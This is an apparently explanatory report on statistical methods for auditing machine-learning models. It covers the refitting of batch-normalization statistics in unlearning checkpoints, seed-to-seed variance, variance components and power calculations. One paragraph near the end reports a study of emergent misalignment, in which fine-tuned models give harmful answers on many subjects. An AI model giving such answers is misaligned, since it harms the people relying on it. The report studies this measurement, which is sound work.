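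Shen and Li computed each shift from two of their own measurements, one with the shipped statistics and one with the refitted ones. The 2 pp tolerance therefore matters less than it seems to, even though it is wider than the 1.2 pp shifts they were looking for. As a stricter check on their setup, they tested the original CIFAR-100 model, before any unlearning. It scored 83.28%, exactly as published, while two slightly different ways of preparing the images gave 82.17% and 81.31%.

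Next, they made sure the weights stayed byte-identical. Their code computes a cryptographic hash of all the trainable weights before and after the refit, and stops if the hash has changed. It also stops if the hash of the statistics has *not* changed, since that would mean the refit had done nothing.

To refit the statistics, they drew 8,000 training images from the kept data and processed them as MU-Bench had during training, with random crops and horizontal flips. They then fitted the layers one at a time from input to output, because each layer's inputs depend on the statistics of the layers before it.

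It would have been simpler to switch the network into training mode and average the statistics of successive batches, but the result would depend on how the images happened to fall into batches. For batches of equal size, the variance of the whole pool is

σ²(pool) = average of the batch variances + variance of the batch means

If two batches have means of 0 and 2 and each has a variance of 1, their average variance is 1, but the variance of all the values together is 2. Shen and Li therefore computed exact statistics over the whole pool, and confirmed that neither image order nor batch size affected accuracy. They took this procedure from Wu and Johnson (2021). *Rethinking Batch in BatchNorm* showed that the way these statistics are estimated can change a model's accuracy.

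Finally, they scored the refitted checkpoint with MU-Bench's evaluation processing, which resizes each image and crops its centre. They scored only images outside the fitting pool, so they set aside 10,000 other kept images to measure retain accuracy.

They repeated the refit ten times for each of the 221 MU-Bench checkpoints that had anchored, with a new sample of kept images and new random crops each time. Ten refits of one checkpoint take less than 40 minutes on part of an A100 GPU, so the procedure takes little compute compared with retraining a model.

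### How ten refits decide one checkpoint

Shen and Li chose a margin of ±1.2 pp before they saw any results. It is the median seed spread in MU-Bench's published numbers, so a shift beyond it is larger than the typical spread between training seeds. A checkpoint counts as *displaced* on one of the three accuracies only if all ten refits raise that accuracy by more than 1.2 pp.

A sign test supports this rule. Suppose a checkpoint's true median shift under refitting is exactly 1.2 pp, the margin. Each refit is then equally likely to land above or below it, so the probability that all ten land above is (1/2)^10, or 0.00098. If the true median is lower, so is the probability. The test assumes that the ten refits are independent, but not that their results are normally distributed.

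With 221 checkpoints, a few could still pass by luck. Shen and Li used the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the false-discovery rate, the expected share of wrong claims among the claims made. They set the limit q at 5%. The procedure remains valid however the checkpoints' results are correlated, which is useful here because many of the checkpoints share a starting model. It accepts the k smallest p-values out of n if the largest of them is at most

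kq/(n·c), where c = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For n = 221, c is about 5.98. Every checkpoint that passes the sign test has the same p-value, 0.00098, so k must be at least 0.00098 × 221 × 5.98/0.05, which rounds up to 26. If fewer than 26 checkpoints pass, the procedure accepts none of them.

This is also why they needed ten refits. With eight, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0039, so at least 104 checkpoints would have had to pass. A very strict margin causes the same problem. At 2.0 pp, 23 checkpoints exceeded the margin in all ten refits, but the procedure could not certify any of them because at least 26 had to pass.

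The ten refits vary only the sample of kept images and the crops. If a checkpoint is displaced, then, its score on these test images depends reliably on which batch-normalization statistics it uses. The sign test does not estimate how the score would change with other test images or another training seed.

### Displaced checkpoints in a method that hardly moves

The number of displaced checkpoints depends on the margin, but it remains substantial at any of the three below.

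| Margin | Displaced on forget accuracy | On retain accuracy | On test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 pp | 56 | 48 | 47 |
| 1.2 pp (chosen in advance) | 47 | 39 | 40 |
| 1.5 pp | 31 | 28 | 30 |

The displaced checkpoints had a median shift of 2.25 pp, about three times the 0.74 pp that Shen and Li allow for recalibration in general. The size of the fitting pool made little difference. With 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 images, the average shift in forget accuracy across the 71 CIFAR-100 checkpoints stayed between 1.18 and 1.19 pp.

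Those 71 checkpoints come from three unlearning methods. Bad teaching trains the model to imitate an incompetent teacher model on the removed examples. Negative gradient changes the weights to increase the error on those examples, and the random-labels method trains the model on wrong answers for them.

| Method | Checkpoints | Average shift in forget accuracy (90% interval) | Displaced checkpoints |
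|---|---|---|---|
| Bad teaching | 18 | +2.47 pp (−0.12 to +5.06) | 12 |
| Negative gradient | 45 | +0.83 pp (+0.49 to +1.17) | 8 |
| Random labels | 8 | +0.35 pp (−0.24 to +0.94) | 0 |

The last column uses eight refits because Shen and Li published the ten-refit counts only as totals. Across all 221 checkpoints, the two extra refits reduced the forget-accuracy count by just one, from 48 to 47.

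For negative gradient, the whole interval lies within ±1.2 pp, so by the usual equivalence test the method's average shift is too small to matter. Eight of its 45 checkpoints are still displaced, because the average is 0.83 pp and the spread around it puts some checkpoints above 1.2 pp. An auditor who read only the average and skipped the refit would be wrong about those eight.

Bad teaching has the opposite problem. Most of its checkpoints are displaced, but its interval is too wide to support any conclusion about the method. Its 18 checkpoints come from three variants of the procedure, and the shift differs a lot between variants, so Shen and Li treat them as three clusters instead of 18 independent results. As with training seeds, they can still make a precise claim about a single checkpoint, even though they can't make one about the recipe. One bad-teaching checkpoint shifted by +3.83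 pp, with a spread of only 0.06 pp across its refits.

Shen and Li tried three ways to predict from the file alone which checkpoints would shift after refitting, and none worked across methods. The most promising predictor, the distance between the checkpoint's weights and the original model's, predicted the shift for all three methods in one of the CIFAR-10 groups but for none of the three on CIFAR-100.

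### Stale statistics or surviving data?

When accuracy on supposedly forgotten images changes with the stored statistics, the statistics may still contain traces of those images. Shen and Li tested this on 20 checkpoints, the ten with the largest shifts and the ten with the smallest. They held the pool at 8,000 images and replaced some of the kept images with removed ones. For a checkpoint that had unlearned 2% of the 50,000 training images, a proportional pool contains 160 removed images, and a more extreme pool contains all 1,000.

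Including the proportional share raised forget accuracy by 0.015 pp on average, and including every removed image raised it by 0.057 pp. The largest average change for any one checkpoint was 0.27 pp. These effects are much smaller than shifts of 2 pp or more.

Shen and Li also compared the statistics themselves, in units of each channel's standard deviation. The shipped statistics differed from the refitted ones by a median of 0.0081 for the ten most displaced checkpoints and 0.0029 for the ten least displaced. Swapping in the proportional share of removed images moved the statistics by only 0.0006 in both groups. So a checkpoint's shift is associated with how far its statistics have drifted from those its present weights produce, not with whose images went into them. Offsets this small can still add up, because a ResNet-50 applies about fifty batch-normalization layers in sequence.

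The clearest evidence comes from networks that Shen and Li trained themselves on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They ran each unlearning procedure twice with the same weight updates, once letting the batch-normalization statistics update as usual and once freezing them. One procedure continued training on kept data only, so no removed image passed through the network. The resulting model's test accuracy was 95.7% with updated statistics and 86.2% with frozen ones. Because the weights were identical, the gap of 9.5 percentage points can only come from the statistics. A refit raised the frozen model's forget accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and changed the other model's by less than 0.01 points.

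These frozen copies are artificial, and Shen and Li judged them too inaccurate for anyone to release. They show that staleness alone can cause a large shift, but not why some released methods leave staler statistics than others. Shen and Li read the releases' code and found that methods that update the statistics on batches containing removed images shifted by 1.90 pp on average, compared with 0.03 pp for methods that never do. This seems at odds with the pool experiment, but that experiment estimated all the statistics at fixed, final weights, whereas an unlearning run collects them while the weights are changing.

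The pool experiment also covers only the proportions of removed data found in these releases. Removed data can matter a great deal when it fills entire batches, as in the collapse to 21.6% that Jawandhia and colleagues reported.

### How the wrong image processing doubled the effect

Shen and Li's first results were wrong because they had fitted the statistics on centrally cropped images, as used for evaluation, while MU-Bench had trained its models on random crops. They noticed the error through a *null control*, which is the same measurement made where the effect is absent by construction. The original CIFAR-100 model had never unlearned anything, so the refit should have barely changed it, but its test accuracy fell by 2.55 percentage points.

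Two things could have caused this, the image processing or the use of exact statistics in place of a moving average. Shen and Li tried all four combinations on the same model:

| Images used for the refit | Exact statistics | Moving average |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation processing | −2.550 pp | −2.583 pp |
| Training processing | −0.077 pp | −0.150 pp |

The image processing accounts for nearly all of the loss, and the averaging rule hardly matters. A random crop often shows only part of an object, enlarged, so its activations differ somewhat from those of a central crop, and the weights were trained with statistics from random crops.

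With the right processing, the largest average shift, that of bad teaching, fell from +5.02 pp to +2.47 pp. The average shift for negative gradient rose from −1.03 pp to +0.83 pp, so the first version had the wrong sign. Shen and Li had to measure all the affected checkpoints again because the error varied, and subtracting 2.55 pp from every result would not have fixed it. For one bad-teaching checkpoint, the correction lowered the shift by 1.3 pp, from 4.13 to 2.83 pp.

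The retrained references in Unlearning Comparator also provide a check on the corrected version. Their shipped statistics come from kept data, so a refit on kept data should reproduce them. The first version changed the references' accuracy on the kept classes by an average of −1.44 pp, compared with +0.01 pp for the corrected version. With the corrected version, the refitted statistics differed from the shipped ones by a median of 0.0019 standard deviations, below the limit of 0.10 that Shen and Li had set in advance.

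MU-Bench's configuration file disagrees with the training script, so auditors who followed the file would not have found the right processing. Auditors should read the code that produced the checkpoint and run a null control before trusting any refit.

### Larger effects in models that the researchers trained themselves

In September 2026, Kalani, Mandal and colleagues posted *The Batch-Norm Illusion*, which applies the same kind of refit to models they trained themselves using nine unlearning methods. According to Shen and Li, the refit reversed headline forget accuracy by up to 78 points, and the effect disappeared in a control without normalization. If a refit restores that much accuracy on "forgotten" images without changing the weights, the model had not forgotten them, and mismatched statistics were hiding what the weights could still do.

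Shen and Li's typical shifts are more than thirty times smaller. They attribute this to counting only checkpoints that met the success criterion of the release they came from, because very large reversals occur in models that are already failing. Their data are consistent with this. In Unlearning Comparator, three checkpoints regained up to 58.6 pp of accuracy on the kept classes, and all three had failed the release's criterion, which requires high accuracy on kept data. One group of SVHN networks with frozen statistics had a test accuracy of only 13%, close to guessing among ten digits, so it had far more accuracy to regain than a working model would, and a refit raised its forget accuracy by 79.6 pp.

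This explanation is plausible, though Shen and Li did not rerun Kalani and colleagues' models. The success criterion also excludes fewer broken models than the explanation suggests. All 40 SVHN checkpoints satisfied MU-Bench's 5 pp rule, including those near 13%, because a model performing at chance scores equally badly on removed and unseen images. To exclude broken models, an auditor also needs to set a minimum test or retain accuracy.

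Batch normalization can distort an audit number outside unlearning too. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced LeWorldModel, a system that learns to predict how a simple environment responds to actions and uses the predictions to plan. In the test environment, TwoRoom, an agent must navigate between two rooms connected by a door. Singh wrote a new implementation, but first ran the released checkpoint as a reference point. The LeWorldModel paper reports that it reaches about 87% of its goals. In Singh's setup it reached 84% of 50 goals with the settings in the released code, and 14% with those in the paper's appendix. An auditor who had followed only the appendix would have concluded that the result does not reproduce.

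In Singh's own models, a batch-normalization layer inflated the validation loss by a factor of up to 300. For three training runs, this hid that the training loss was flat or falling. Singh says the problem occurs when the stored variance is far smaller than the scale of the activations and the weights are still changing. The layer divides by √(σ² + ε), so when σ is 0.01, an error of 0.1 in the stored mean becomes an error of about 10 in the output. If the loss squares errors, a 17-fold increase in the error raises the loss almost 300-fold. The original authors' checkpoint has no variance that small, so the problem did not affect it.

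After Singh refitted the statistics, probes for the agent's position explained almost the same share of the variance in two of the new models, 99.77% in the first and 99.71% in the second. During training, the probes had explained 99.2% to 99.7% in the first model and 93.1% to 95.3% in the second. But Singh also fitted both new probes in the same way on the same 4,000 frames, and attributes the earlier gap to the small samples used for the training-time probes. The first model's new probe had also scored 99.77% before the refit. The close agreement is therefore weak evidence that the refit helped. All of Singh's results come from a single training seed.

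### Should an audit use the checkpoint as shipped?

One could object that an audit should test a checkpoint with the statistics in the file, because that is how a customer who downloads it will run it. Shen and Li accept this. They describe their refit as a second defensible convention rather than a correction, and advise against overwriting the shipped statistics.

The objection seems right for a claim about what this file does today, but it is less convincing when the audit compares an unlearned model with a retrained reference. In Unlearning Comparator, the refit raised the references' accuracy on kept classes by only 0.01 pp, but it raised the average for a method called AdvNegGrad by 1.92 pp, with an increase for all ten classes. Some of the published gap between AdvNegGrad and the reference therefore comes from the statistics rather than the weights, and a reader can't tell how much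 from the shipped numbers alone. The ten AdvNegGrad models all started from one trained network, so they are weak evidence of how the method would behave with another.

This argument does not apply to MU-Bench, which supplies most of the checkpoints, because its criterion involves no retrained reference, but a practical argument does. Developers routinely recompute normalization statistics when they prune a model, average several sets of weights or prepare a model for low-precision hardware. A customer who does any of this to a displaced checkpoint will get a model closer to the refitted one, and the published forget accuracy may no longer describe it. In a few cases the refit changed a pass into a fail or the reverse. It therefore makes sense to keep the shipped number as the main result and publish the shift under a named refit beside it.

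### Which models carry this kind of state

Shen and Li also found the effect outside the two releases. They trained 45 unlearned checkpoints on CIFAR-100 with a different architecture, VGG-16, and found 20 displaced beyond that group's own margin of 1.87 pp, one of them by 13.3 pp. But every model in which they found the effect is an image classifier with batch normalization. Most current language models use layer normalization or a close relative, which computes its statistics from each input and stores none. Such models therefore have no statistics to refit, and none of these figures apply to them.

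Shen and Li repeated the exercise with quantization scales because these can exist in any architecture. A common way to store activations as 8-bit integers is to run sample inputs through the model, find the largest absolute value at each point in the network, and divide it by 127 to get the scale, so one unusual image can set a scale. Shen and Li fitted the scales on 512 kept images, thirteen times for each of 118 checkpoints (71 ResNets and 47 transformers with no batch normalization).

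None of the 118 models was displaced on any of the three accuracies. About 12% of the scales in the ResNets and 11% in the transformers changed depending on whether the sample included removed images, but the changes were too small to affect the published numbers much. When Shen and Li fitted the scales *only* on removed images, three ResNets moved past the margin, one of them by 6.1 pp, but no transformer did. The null result covers one quantization scheme at one setting, and the procedure reliably detects only shifts of about 2 pp or more. Shen and Li did not test calibration temperatures or other fitted values.

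An auditor can't always tell from a model's type whether it contains stored normalization statistics. LeWorldModel is built mainly from transformers, which normally use layer normalization, but a batch-normalization layer after its encoder distorted Singh's validation loss. Searching the checkpoint file for stored means and variances is safer.

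## Measuring and reporting the spread across training seeds

Shen and Li could base their 1.2 pp margin on seed spread because MU-Bench had published results for several training seeds. Few releases include such results, so an auditor who wants to make a claim about a training recipe usually has to run the training several times or persuade the developer to do so.

### Training one recipe several times

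Suppose the software firm wants to show that its recipe produces complaint classifiers that score about 80%, whichever seed it uses. It first has to decide whether to vary the initial weights, the order of the training examples, or both. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2024) cites studies that disagree about which matters more. In one of them, changing a single bit of the starting weights made two models disagree as much as independent runs do. The firm's next model will differ from the current one in both respects, so it makes sense to vary both.

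Everything else should stay the same, including the training data, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and the 500 test messages. The firm should redo every fitting step in each run, following the same written rule. It should also choose the seeds in advance and report every run, because leaving out bad runs would make the recipe look better and more consistent than it is.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, followed a procedure like this with small agents that learn to find a ball in a grid world. A plan file listed all the seeds before training began. When a restart and a memory shortage interrupted two runs, Reveron-Fonseca repeated them with the same seeds. Retraining three seeds from an earlier pilot reproduced their weights bit for bit. This last check is worth copying, because if a repeated seed gives different weights, something besides the seed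 is contributing to the spread.

For the firm, a sufficient report might be: "Five runs, with initial weights and data order varied, scored 80.0%, 78.6%, 81.2%, 79.4% and 77.8% on the same 500 messages. The mean is 79.4%, the standard deviation 1.3 pp and the range 3.4 pp." The individual values let readers calculate any other statistic and spot any outliers.

The report has to specify *training* seeds because "seed" is ambiguous. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images, gives standard deviations below 0.5 points "across 3 seeds". Those come from running one finished model three times, with settings that make it choose its most likely answer each time. They don't measure how much retraining would change the scores.

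### How little a few runs reveal about the spread

A standard deviation from a few runs is a very rough estimate. If the results follow a normal distribution and n runs have standard deviation s, the 95% interval for the true value σ runs from

s√((n−1)/χ²₀.₉₇₅) to s√((n−1)/χ²₀.₀₂₅)

where the χ² values are the points of the chi-square distribution with n−1 degrees of freedom that have 97.5% and 2.5% of the probability below them.

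| Training runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation | 95% interval for the recipe's mean | Average range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5s to 6.3s | mean ± 2.5s | 1.7σ |
| 5 | 0.6s to 2.9s | mean ± 1.2s | 2.3σ |
| 10 | 0.7s to 1.8s | mean ± 0.7s | 3.1σ |
| 30 | 0.8s to 1.3s | mean ± 0.4s | 4.1σ |

The true standard deviation behind the firm's 1.3 pp could therefore be anywhere from 0.8 to 3.7 pp. A report must say whether its spread is a standard deviation or a range because, as the last column shows, the range tends to grow with more runs even when the recipe hasn't changed.

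In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026, preprint), Kirouane and Petrocheilos discovered late how much their results depended on the seed. They were fine-tuning a 36-billion-parameter model from Alibaba to reason in Greek, and had spent several weeks building new training corpora because accuracy on their 1,000-item test was not improving. They then trained one configuration with three seeds. The runs differed in the initial values of the added weights and the order of the data.

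| Seed | Accuracy | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 3% |

Across the three training seeds, the standard deviation is 4.4 pp and the range is 7.7 pp, larger than any effect of data or recipe the paper had measured. The paper describes training variance as roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 pp. If that is a 95% margin, as is usual, the matching standard deviation is about 1.7 pp, and the seed spread is about 2.5 times as large. But with only three runs, the 95% interval for the true seed standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 pp. The data support the claim that seeds matter more here than which items were sampled, but they don't establish a particular ratio.

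Even that interval assumes a normal distribution, which looks doubtful. Two runs scored about the same, and the third did much worse, partly because it often failed to give its answer in the requested form. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that the recipe may fail occasionally, perhaps in one run out of three. A standard deviation is a poor summary of such a recipe. One failure in three runs is also compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

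A rough estimate of the spread also makes it hard to plan the next experiment. One team calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 pp, would take about 11 seeds for each version of the recipe. That number would fall to 3 if the true standard deviation were at the bottom of its interval and rise to about 400 if it were at the top.

Other measurements of the same three models hardly varied. All three reasoned in Greek on essentially every question, and their typical reasoning length was between 132 and 152 words. An auditor therefore has to measure the seed spread separately for each published number. One accuracy effect of 6.9 pp held up because the comparison used 15 separately trained models rather than one run of each kind.

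### Gains that change sign

A small average gain can turn into a loss with another seed. In the preprint *Phantom Gains* (2026), Xu, Yan and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on its own solutions to mathematics problems. The model answered each problem eight times, and they kept only the solutions whose final answer matched the majority. For comparison, they also trained it on correct solutions from a larger model. They tested it on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 128 answers to each.

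| Source of the training solutions | Change in accuracy for three seeds | Mean change and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 pp | +0.8 pp (−5.1 to +6.8) |
| A larger model | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 pp | +14.5 pp (+11.0 to +18.0) |

The intervals are calculated from the three values using Student's t distribution. Evaluation noise can't explain the change of sign, because three separate evaluations of the untrained model gave 18.0%, 17.8% and 17.9%. On a second set of problems, majority-vote training changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 percentage points.

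Xu and colleagues advise using at least three seeds, all scored on the same problems. Three seeds were more than enough to show the larger model's effect. For majority voting, they showed that a single run would have been misleading, but not whether the method helps on average.

They also declined to report a p-value of 0.0076 from combining the problem-level results of two seeds. The test treats those two runs as the only ones of interest, so adding problems makes the result look more precise but gives no information about how a third run would turn out.

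Rankings can be just as unstable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler features. On nine of the metrics, a different variant scored best with each of three training seeds.

### Separating seeds, items and evaluation noise

Extra training runs are expensive, so auditors need to know when more test items or repeated evaluations would serve them better. Reveron-Fonseca's study shows how to work this out. It compared an agent with memory and one without, trained each with 30 seeds, and tested every trained agent on the same 64 maps. The agents choose their moves partly at random, so Reveron-Fonseca played each agent on each map three more times. This is a *crossed* design, in which every run meets every item. The result y for seed s, map m and repetition r is

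y = μ + a(s) + b(m) + ab(s,m) + e(s,m,r)

where μ is the overall average and a(s) is how much better or worse than average a seed is across all maps. b(m) is how easy a map is for every agent, and ab(s,m) is how much better a particular seed does on a particular map than those two effects would predict. The remainder, e, is what changes when the same agent plays the same map again. Each term has its own variance.

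Analysis of variance estimates the variance components by subtraction. The variation between repetitions gives the variance of e. Differences between seeds on particular maps contain both e and the interaction ab, so subtracting the part due to e leaves the interaction. The same method then separates the seed effect from e and ab.

For the agent without memory, the estimates were as follows. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

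| Source | Variance for one episode | Contribution to a run's score on 64 maps |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
| Seed × map interaction | 0.0184 | 0.0003 |
| Evaluation noise | 0.1313 | 0.0021 |
| Map | 0.0911 | 0 on the same maps, 0.0014 on new ones |

The variance contributions on the same maps add up to about 0.0055, or a standard deviation of 7.4 pp between runs. Evaluation noise makes up 37% of that variance. Repeating the evaluation many times would remove this noise, but the standard deviation would still be 5.9 pp.

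When comparing two recipes, the auditor applies the model to the differences between paired runs. Let V be the variance of the difference for one pair:

V = σ²(seed) + σ²(seed × item)/M + σ²(noise)/(M·R)

with M items and R evaluations of each run. To detect a true gap δ in a two-sided test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of success (80% *power*), the number of seed pairs needed is approximately

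n = (1.96 + 0.84)² V/δ² = 7.85 V/δ²

Suppose the paired standard deviation is 1.5 pp, so V is 2.25. Detecting a gap of 1 pp then takes 7.85 × 2.25 = 17.7, or 18 seeds for each recipe. Detecting a gap of 2 pp takes a quarter of that, 4.4, which rounds up to 5. The formula uses a normal approximation, which slightly underestimates the number of seeds needed when there are so few runs. A paired t-test would need about 20 seeds for the 1 pp gap and 7 for the 2 pp gap.

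In the grid world, the agent with memory succeeded 84.0% of the time and the other agent 58.9%, so a few seeds would have been enough to detect the gap. With one evaluation per run, detecting a gap of 20 percentage points takes 3 seeds, a gap of 10 points takes 11, and a gap of 5 points takes 43. Evaluating each run three times only reduces the 43 seeds to 36, because most of the variance comes from the training seeds.

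Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each run had "acquired" the task, based on its scores during training. About 76% of the variance in this yes-or-no result was evaluation noise, though the estimate is imprecise. Repeating the evaluation is clearly worthwhile for this measure, since detecting a 10 pp difference in the share of runs that acquire the task would take 93 seeds with one evaluation and 46 with three.

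If the claim extends to new maps, even unlimited seeds may not make the estimate precise enough. The map term alone gives the memoryless agent's score a 95% margin of more than 7 pp, and only more maps can reduce it.

Pairing runs by seed number seems to have helped very little here. The agents' scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 pp, so differences between unrelated runs would have a standard deviation of √(8.7² + 8.2²), or 12.0 pp. The published interval for the gap implies almost the same figure for the paired runs. The two networks have different structures, so starting them from the same seed doesn't make them similar. Auditors should calculate the paired standard deviation from their own runs rather than assume that pairing reduces it.

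### Nested runs

Some repetitions belong to only one training run. If an auditor trains eight models and fits eight probes to each, with a different random start for each probe, the probes are *nested* within the models, since a probe fitted to one model's activations can't be used with another. For a training runs and b fits in each, the variance of the overall mean is

σ²(training)/a + σ²(fit)/(ab)

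If the standard deviation is 2 pp between training runs and 1 pp between fits, the mean of the 64 scores from an 8 × 8 design (eight training runs with eight fits each) has a standard error of √(4/8 + 1/64), or 0.72 pp. Someone who treated the 64 scores as independent would report √(5/64), or 0.28 pp. Fitting 64 probes to a single model would give a standard error of about 2.0 pp, because the training variance would not average out. Once the auditor has a few fits per model, it is better to spend the remaining money on another training run.

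Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used data with this kind of structure to study what resources auditors need. In one experiment, they trained 1,650 small classifiers and used a probe to estimate the gap in how each one treated two groups, based on its responses to between 4 and 100 queries. Each classifier has only one true gap, however many sets of queries an auditor draws from it, so they divided the classifiers into training and test sets, with no classifier in both. Their experiment on detecting lies used up to 3,000 queries per model but only four language models, so the sample size for a claim about language models in general is closer to four than to 12,000.

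Test prompts create a similar problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies models that give harmful answers on many subjects after being fine-tuned on bad advice about one. In one group of three training seeds, 27.7% of 2,100 answers were misaligned. The answers came from only 83 prompts, so Nadaf treats the prompt as the independent unit, which gives a 95% interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. If all the answers were independent, the interval would be only 25.8% to 29.6%.

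An interval based on prompts still doesn't show how much the rate would change after retraining. An auditor can include this by adding the variance across seeds, divided by the number of seeds, to the variance from prompts. Nadaf's interval corresponds to a standard error of 3.4 pp. If the rates for the three seeds had a standard deviation of, say, 4 pp, the combined standard error would be √(3.4² + 4²/3), or 4.1 pp, and the margin would grow from about ±6.7 to ±8.0 pp. Even this margin would be too narrow, because a standard deviation estimated from only three seeds is so uncertain.

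### Seed spread and sampling error in earlier studies

Two older studies measured seed spread on a larger scale. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) trained models for five tasks, including image classification and predicting which peptides bind to immune proteins. They varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 runs each. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the data.

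Bouthillier and colleagues found that their search for good hyperparameters added, on average, as much variance as the initial weights. They therefore recommend varying as many sources of variance as possible, including the hyperparameter search. This seems to contradict the advice to hold everything but the seed fixed.

A firm that reuses its settings every quarter can leave them fixed when it measures seed spread, but one that searches for new settings each time should repeat the search for every run, because the search is then part of the recipe. Suppose the initial weights and the search each contribute a standard deviation of 1 pp. If the firm searches once and then trains five models, the mean of their scores has a standard error of √(1 + 1/5), or 1.1 pp, because all five share the same search result. If it repeats the search for each model, the standard error is √(2/5), or 0.6 pp.

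Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten language models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). Only the initial weights differed. They concluded that seed variance is generally well below the 95% confidence interval from sampling test questions. But their comparison sets one standard deviation against a margin of 1.96 standard errors. Dividing the margins by 1.96 gives a fairer comparison:

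| Test | Questions | Standard deviation across seeds | Published 95% margin | Standard error from sampling questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 pp | ±0.93 pp | 0.47 pp |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 pp | ±3.98 pp | 2.03 pp |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.41 pp | ±0.87 pp | 0.44 pp |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 0.60 pp | ±1.04 pp | 0.53 pp |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 pp | ±1.07 pp | 0.55 pp |
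| MATH | 5,000 | 0.23 pp | ±0.28 pp | 0.14 pp |

By this measure, seed spread is larger than sampling error on 5 of their 14 tests. This makes the Greek result look less unusual, although the spreads here are much smaller in absolute terms.

The seed figures are averages over 21 checkpoints saved during training, and the spread at the final checkpoint can differ from them. That final spread was 1.75 percentage points on HumanEval and 0.12 on HellaSwag. All ten models also saw the data in the same order, so the spread may be larger when both the seed and the data order change.

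### Is most of the spread harmless?

Jordan argues that much of the variation between runs comes from which images happen to be in the test set, not from some seeds producing better models. He trained 60,000 models at each of four training lengths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. At the longest training length, accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by more than 1 pp. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into halves. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 pp better than average on the other.

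The explanation is that each run gets a somewhat different set of difficult images wrong. If ε is the share of runs that misclassify a given image, and runs make their errors on different images independently, the variance of test accuracy across seeds is

(1/n²) × the sum of ε(1−ε) over all n images

This variance would exist even if every run had the same accuracy on an infinite supply of images. Subtracting it from the observed variance gives an estimate of how much the runs really differ in quality. After long training, the standard deviation across runs was 0.149 pp for test-set accuracy but only 0.033 pp for estimated quality. In terms of the crossed model, nearly all the variance was seed × item interaction rather than a general seed effect, which is the reverse of the result for the grid-world agents.

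The formula simplifies further when there are only two classes. Earlier researchers found that two networks trained with the same recipe disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. With two classes, they disagree on an item with probability 2ε(1−ε), because one has to be right and the other wrong. The average of ε(1−ε) is therefore about half the error rate, and the variance is about the error rate divided by 2n. The firm's five classifiers were wrong on 20.6% of 500 messages on average, so the predicted standard deviation is √(0.206/1000), or 1.4 pp. The observed figure was 1.3 pp, so there is no sign that some seeds produced better classifiers than others.

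Jordan's argument seems convincing for image classifiers trained to convergence and tested on the same kind of images, but Jordan also shows cases where it doesn't apply. After only four epochs of training, the standard deviation was 0.56 pp on the test set and 0.52 pp in estimated quality, so some seeds did produce better models than others. The same was true of fine-tuning BERT-Large, a language model, and of tests on data unlike the training data. The Greek study also seems to be an exception, because its seed spread was larger than sampling error, and independent errors can't produce more variance than sampling error does. Many audits examine briefly fine-tuned models or unfamiliar data, so an auditor can't assume that the spread is harmless.

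Even harmless spread affects a published number. A developer who trains 50 models and releases the one with the best test score will publish a score that the model probably won't match on new data. An audit report should therefore describe how the developer chose the released checkpoint.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, objects to treating a gap larger than the seed spread as statistically significant. Runs that differ only in seed all answer the same questions, so their spread leaves out most of the uncertainty about which questions were in the test. Wang also compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If seeds had no effect beyond chance, about 5% of pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. The share was higher than that on Natural Questions and lower on HellaSwag, which agrees with the converted figures from Madaan and colleagues.

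Wang's criticism is right, but a test based only on questions can show that two particular checkpoints differ even when the difference comes entirely from their seeds. To claim that one recipe is better than another on new questions, an auditor has to account for both seeds and questions, as the crossed model does.

An auditor cannot estimate the spread across training seeds from a single run. When a model samples its answers at random, question-level results give a very good estimate of how much the total score would vary, because the random choices are separate for each question. Wang points out that this method fails for training seeds, because one seed can affect many answers at once.

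### When only one training run is affordable

A developer who has spent millions on a training run will rarely repeat it for an audit. The auditor can still publish the number as a fact about the checkpoint and add, "We tested one training run and did not measure seed spread." That number supports no claim about the training recipe. For a two-class classifier, Jordan's formula gives a rough minimum for the spread on the test set, provided that training converged and the test data resemble the training data.

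Auditors can save compute by measuring the spread in smaller models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* used several seeds for tools trained on 300 million tokens but only one for those trained on 1.5 billion, where repeats would have taken too much compute. The larger tools differed much more from each other, so one seed was probably enough to compare them broadly. However, seed spread doesn't always change smoothly with scale. In Jordan's experiments, fine-tuning produced real differences in quality between runs of BERT-Large but very little between runs of the smaller BERT-Base, so an auditor who tested only BERT-Base would have missed the problem.

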